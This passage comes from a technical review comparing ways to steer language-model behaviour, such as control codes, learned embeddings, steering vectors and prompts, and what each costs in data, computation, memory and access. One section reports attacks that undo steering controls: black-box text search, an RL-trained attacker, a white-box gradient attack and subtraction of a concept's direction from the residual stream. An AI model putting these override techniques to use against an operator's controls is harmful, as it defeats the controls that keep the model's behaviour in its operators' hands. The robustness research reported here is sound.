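The closest comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size that had seen 300 billion tokens, against about 500 billion for Mancelle. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on Mancelle's ordinary conversations. They also made two versions that trained further on the steered conversations, with the concept in the input. One received a written instruction. The other received a SteerLM-style list of units and levels, which makes it the nearest thing here to an ordinary trained-in code. A judge model scored replies for 100 concepts from 0 to 2, with each control at the setting where the concept was strongest:

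| Model and control | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, difference-of-means vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, trained on instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, trained on lists of units | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
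| Qwen2.5-3B, difference-of-means vector | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.40 |

At similar steering strength, Mancelle produced far more readable text than the vectors did. But Pythia, when trained on written instructions, steered more strongly than Mancelle and was slightly more fluent. It helped Pythia that the instructions had the same form in training and in the test. Without an attacker, the special channel had no clear advantage over training the model to follow instructions in its ordinary input. Qwen, which was pretrained on over 10 trillion tokens, did nearly as well as Mancelle with only a prompt and wrote much better.

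### Attacks through the input

Castillo and colleagues then added text or input vectors to the user's message that were meant to remove the concept and leave a usable reply. In one attack, a language model proposed such text and kept whatever worked. In another, reinforcement learning trained an attacker model to write it. Both are black-box attacks, which see only the replies. The third is a white-box attack, which uses the model's gradients to adjust a few input vectors that correspond to no words. The tests covered 50 concepts:

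| Model and control | Concept score kept after the search | Concepts broken by the trained attacker | Concept score kept after the white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, trained on instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia, trained on lists of units | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
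| Qwen2.5-3B, difference-of-means vector | 84% | 6 of 12 | 67% |

The middle column counts only concepts that the control had clearly expressed before the attack. The vector on Qwen had clearly expressed only 12 of the 50, so its 84% is another case where the attack had little to remove.

Plain prompts were the easiest to undo. A single proposal from the search halved the concept score on Qwen, from 1.24 to 0.62. Training made a control in the input much harder to remove. After the search, Pythia with trained instructions still expressed the concept more than Mancelle did (1.41 against 1.23). Mancelle led against the stronger attackers. After the white-box attack, it scored 1.06 when steered from examples, while no control on the other models scored above 0.60.

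It is unclear how much of this comes from the separate channel. Unlike Mancelle, Pythia was trained on the steered conversations only after pretraining and received the concept in the ordinary text. In a stricter test, Castillo and colleagues compared the 400-million-parameter Mancelle with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. After four attacks, Mancelle scored 1.25 to 1.50 and the ordinary model at most 0.83, so model size and data do not explain the difference. But the ordinary model was controlled only with prompts, vectors and fine-tuning. Isolating the channel would take a comparison with an ordinary model that had a code placed in its text from the start of pretraining.

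The concepts were also closer to topics than to values (one was terms about connections in electrical circuits), and the replies were at most 128 tokens. Removing a topic from a short answer is a different task from persuading a chatbot over several messages that a friend doesn't deserve loyalty.

### Who can set or override a control

Mancelle protects only against attacks made through the input. Castillo and colleagues could remove 39% of the concept score in the version steered from examples, while keeping at least 80% of its fluency, by subtracting the concept's direction from the residual stream. The same attack removed 51% to 65% of the effect of difference-of-means vectors, but only 10% to 16% of the effect of prompts. Mancelle also feeds learned vectors directly into attention in 14 layers. When the white-box attacker could set these too, the model kept only 28% of its concept score.

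Chatbot users can normally only write text. If the control is a token in the model's vocabulary, a user might try typing it, so the operator can reserve a special token for the control and delete it from users' messages. A control made of ordinary words, like SteerLM's, is harder to filter because a user can write "toxicity:9" in many ways. A learned input embedding has no written form, so users can't type it. Filtering stops users from setting a control, but they can still argue against it or, as the attacks on Pythia show, find other text that weakens it.

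Users can't change a steering vector directly, but they might in principle find text that works like the opposite of a loyalty vector, since Akar's search found text that reproduced a vector for answering in German. Mancelle has a similar weakness, because the model predicts its own units from the conversation and hostile text could distort the prediction. The trained attacker was able to try this but rarely succeeded. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting the weakness would require white-box access.

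The same barrier can also limit the operator. Xenos and colleagues point out that steering can't be applied through an interface that accepts only text. A business that rents its model through such an interface can write prompts, and can use trained codes if the provider offers them, but only the provider can add a vector. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can leave out the code, drop the vector or subtract one of their own.

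## Data, computation and access each method needs

An operator who runs a model with public weights can use a trained-in code, a learned input embedding or a steering vector, so the choice depends partly on how much computation each needs. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), the paper that introduced FLAS, divides the computation for steering into one-time training, setup for each new concept, and extra work for each generated token. The same division applies to conditioning tokens. A method that needs little computation in one of these parts can need a lot in another. For example, HyperSteer adds no work per generated token, but the paper reports a 3.54× overhead for processing the input on a 2-billion-parameter model.

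### What the operator has to collect

Training a model to respond to a loyalty code requires scored replies at every loyalty level and enough hardware to train the whole model. Learning an embedding for a frozen model requires many questions, an instruction the model already follows, and access to the model's gradients, but no scores. Computing a difference-of-means vector requires only contrastive pairs and software that can read and change activations.

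Language models can write most of this material. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write SteerScope's pairs, and Radevski and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 50,000 prompts per behaviour, or 750,000 in total. The embedding therefore reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of text.

The table sets the amount of data in each study beside the effect it achieved:

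| Study | Year | Control | Data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | 2019 | Trained-in codes | 140 GB of text for all codes | 19% of negative openings continued positively |
| Dong and colleagues | 2023 | Trained-in codes | More than 348,600 conversations for seven attributes | 655.75 points against 629.25 for ChatGPT-3.5, at one setting |
| Guo and colleagues | 2024 | Trained-in codes | 114,000 examples, then 120,000 pairs, for three qualities | Helpfulness from 1.3 at level 1 to 6.9 at level 5, out of 10 |
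| Castillo and colleagues | 2026 | Separate control channel | 54 billion distinct tokens, then 1.25 million conversations, for 844 units | Concept score of 1.31 out of 2 |
| Radevski and colleagues | 2026 | Learned embeddings | 50,000 prompts per behaviour | 92.0% of answers met the constraint on Qwen3-8B (prompt: 91.7%) |
| Turner and colleagues | 2023 | Vector | One pair of prompts | Completions with wedding words from 2% to over 90% |
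| Panickssery and colleagues | 2023 | Vectors | 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour | Corrigibility from 0.57 to 0.83, sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.60 |
| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | Vectors with variable strength | 100 pairs per value | 79–87% of answers prioritised the value (prompt: 30–43%) |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 2026 | Two vectors per answer | About 137 pairs per value | Correlation with the user's values from 0.13 to 0.34 on Llama (prompt: 0.37) |
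| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Difference of means | 72 pairs per concept | Concept score up 0.31 out of 2 (prompt: 0.96) |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | A-PSR | 72 pairs per concept | Concept score up 1.31 out of 2 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks differ too much. Keeping an answer between 70 and 90 words is a different problem from mentioning weddings, and only two of the studies tested Schwartz's values. The data sizes are also what the researchers chose to use, which may be far more than the methods need. Guo and colleagues' first stage used 38,000 examples per quality, fewer than the 50,000 prompts used for each learned embedding.

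The two SteerScope rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same data, model and judge. A-PSR had about four times as large an effect as the difference of means when both used the same 72 pairs, so how a developer uses the pairs can matter more than how many there are. SteerScope may also be a hard test for simple vectors. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites evidence that the difference of means controls general traits, such as sycophancy, more easily than it makes a model mention particular content. It also cites work in which researchers trained a vector for a safety-related behaviour on a single example.

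### Training time and memory

A rough calculation shows how the training costs compare. Running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Sending gradients back through the frozen network takes two more, and computing gradients for the weights takes another two. For a learned embedding, the frozen model also has to run a second time as the teacher, which brings its total to six as well. With 8 billion parameters, 300 tokens per text, and hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the figures are:

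| Route | Texts | Tokens | Operations per parameter and token | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 144 | 43,200 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| Learned embedding | 50,000, used twice | 30 million | 6 | 1 hour |
| Trained-in code | 114,000, used once | 34 million | 6 | 1.1 hours |

Freezing the weights therefore saves little computation in this example, but it does save memory. Full training with Adam, a standard optimiser, usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB here, before counting activations. The frozen weights take 16 GB, and the optimiser stores state for only one embedding.

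These times exclude writing the data, loading the model and repeating failed runs. In practice, even methods without gradient training take longer than a few seconds. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that preparing its intervention takes about 15 minutes, including finding the parts of the activations to steer, and needs no more GPU memory than ordinary use of the model.

Building the control into pretraining takes far more computation and storage. Castillo and colleagues used 5% to 10% of their computing budget on labelling, and their compressed dataset takes up 2.7 TB. They limited the labelling by reusing the same text for almost ten epochs. They estimate that with fresh text throughout, labelling would have needed about half as much computation as pretraining. In return, a new concept needs only 144 example texts or a one-sentence description. This method suits a developer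 who is pretraining a model anyway and expects to need many controls, but it can't add loyalty to an existing model.

### Tuning and testing

Tuning a steering vector takes much longer than building it. Suppose an operator tests each of 32 layers at one strength, then 14 strengths at the best layer, with 100 questions per setting. The operator must then generate and judge 4,600 answers across 46 settings. Testing every strength at every layer would take 44,800 answers. Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths for most adjustable methods, but avoided the search over layers by fixing the layer in advance.

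Even a careful search may not find one steering coefficient that suits every question. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes reducing the computation this search takes by predicting, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed.

Conditioning tokens that name a level get their strength from the labels, so the operator has less to tune after training. But changing the learning rate or the mix of examples requires retraining. *DIAL* (2026) also moves the tuning of activation steering into training. It trains an adapter with 20.6 million parameters that uses an instruction and a requested strength to calculate how to change each activation. Training uses classifier-free guidance at strengths between 0.5 and 2 as its signal, so nobody has to label replies. The researchers collected 98,625 instructions, and the adapter needs no fitting for a new instruction. This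 would be excessive for a single loyalty control, but an operator with hundreds of requests could use one adapter for all of them.

Testing costs roughly the same for every control, and can easily exceed the cost of building a vector. For each concept and strength, SteerScope's tests of effect and side effects use up to 310 questions:

- 10 open-ended instructions, with three judge scores for each answer
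- 60 questions on knowledge, truthfulness and bias
- 160 on language understanding
- 40 on mathematics and instruction following
- 40 harmful or harmless requests

Testing a vector built from 144 texts at 14 strengths, along with the unsteered model, takes 4,650 questions. This is too few to judge one loyalty vector, because SteerScope averages its results over 50 or 500 concepts. With only 20 MMLU questions, one changed answer moves the score by five points.

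### Memory and speed in use

While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and value vectors of earlier tokens in an attention cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128, a hidden size of 4,096, and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. One extra token stores

2 × 8 × 128 × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

where the first 2 counts the key and the value vector. A steering vector stores

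4,096 × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes = 8 KiB

The vector is 16 times smaller, and one copy serves every conversation. The difference grows when many people use the chatbot at once:

| Control | One conversation | 1,000 conversations with separate copies of the token or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 128 KiB | 125 MiB |
| 100-token prompt | 12.5 MiB | 12.2 GiB |
| Vector at one layer | 8 KiB | 8 KiB |
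| Different vector at each layer | 256 KiB | 256 KiB |

If a token or prompt always comes first, serving software can store it once for all conversations. Radevski and colleagues' tokens come after the user's question, so each conversation needs its own copy. But one token adds little to the 512 MiB that a 4,096-token conversation takes up.

Wu (2025), in the Stanford note *On representation steering*, gives the cache size as

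x · (d_k + d_v) · L

numbers for x tokens and L layers. His example sets d_k and d_v to 64, which gives 4,096 numbers, or 8 KiB, for one token. That would make a token exactly as large as a vector. But the widths have to cover all the key-value heads. In the model above they are both 8 × 128 = 1,024, and the formula then gives 128 KiB.

The correction doesn't affect a prompt's share of the cache, which equals its share of the tokens. A 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of a 4,096-token context, close to the note's figure of about 2.5%. Wu underestimates the overhead of longer prompts. He says prompts of up to 400 tokens add less than 5% once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens and less than 1% beyond 16,000, but 400 tokens are 9.8% of 4,096 and 2.4% of 16,384.

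Wu's figures for computation are also inconsistent. For a 400-token prompt in a 16,384-token context, the text gives an overhead of 0.001% and the table 0.06%, while the note's own formula gives 0.11%. For the model above, assuming 8 billion parameters and 32 query heads, the prompt adds about 0.9% to the computation needed to generate each token. A single conditioning token adds 0.002%, and a vector at one layer adds 0.00003%. Even so, Wu is right that lower computation is a weak argument for steering by itself, because a prompt adds so little during generation. A long prompt does add computation when the model first reads the input, unless the software has already cached the prompt.

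The engineering may take more work than the added computation. Ordinary serving software can handle a trained-in code because it is part of the input. A learned embedding needs an extra entry in the model's embedding table, or software that accepts embeddings directly. A steering vector needs code that adds it between layers, and if the software processes several customers' requests together, it has to add the right vector at the right strength to each one. Wu also lists the extra files and integration work as disadvantages of vectors and adapters.

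Better software can remove much of the delay. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) builds steering into vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, and reports speeds 10.8 to 22.3 times those of earlier steering frameworks. This speedup shows how slow research code can be, but it isn't a comparison with an unsteered model. *DIAL* makes that comparison and reports that Gemma-2-9B kept 96% to 99% of its normal throughput in vLLM, even though DIAL's adapter does more work per token than a fixed vector. Adjusting a token's strength with classifier-free guidance takes much more computation, because the model has to run twice for every token it generates.

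### When something changes

The initial cost matters less if the operator has to pay it again every few months. Three kinds of change are likely:

| Change | Trained-in code | Learned embedding | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value | Label replies for it, train the model again and retest the old codes | Train one more embedding | Build and tune one more vector |
| New definition of loyalty | Relabel the replies and train again | Rewrite the instruction and train the embedding again | Rewrite the pairs, then rebuild and retune the vector |
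| New base model | Train the new model on the saved labels | Train every embedding again | Rebuild and retune every vector |

Adding a value is hardest with trained-in codes because all the codes share the same weights, so training a fairness code can change what the loyalty code does. If the developer added the codes in pretraining, they may have to repeat it to add a missing value. Castillo and colleagues chose a broad vocabulary of 844 units partly to avoid this. They can also produce settings for a new concept from a one-sentence description, but for concepts the method had not been fitted to, these settings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41 with those calculated from examples.

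Adding a new embedding doesn't change the existing ones. Radevski and colleagues trained an extra token for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and combined it with their older tokens without retraining the "and" token. Separate steering vectors are just as easy to add, with some exceptions. Radevski and colleagues point out that if a method forces the vectors to be orthogonal, adding a behaviour means recomputing all of them. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average over all values from each vector, so their vectors also change when the list of values grows. In every case, the operator still has to test the new control together with the old ones.

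Even a slight change to a value's definition can require a lot of work on the data. If "loyalty" now includes the user's employer, many replies that used to count as loyal no longer do, and their labels or pairs have to change. With a prompt, the operator only has to edit a sentence and repeat the tests.

Steering vectors and token embeddings learned on one base model are unreliable on another. The two models can have different hidden sizes, and even if the sizes match, the same direction may represent something else. An old vector or embedding might still work on a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model, but the operator would have to check. The questions, labels, instructions and pairs are the most valuable part to keep, because they are ordinary text and can be reused with the new model. The operator would still need to repeat the search for a steering layer and coefficient.

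### What access each control requires

Making a control and using it can require different kinds of access. Once someone has trained a model to respond to a control code, any customer can use the code by sending text, if the interface allows it. Using a learned embedding requires an interface that accepts it as input, and using a steering vector requires access to the model's activations during every answer.

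A customer with only text access can use only prompts and the provider's conditioning codes. If the provider also offers fine-tuning on uploaded examples, the customer could train a SteerLM-style code, since "loyalty:4" is ordinary text and needs no new token. The provider could also offer its own embeddings or vectors as named settings, such as a loyalty slider, without giving customers access to the weights. Customers would then depend on the provider's definition of loyalty and might not learn when it changed.
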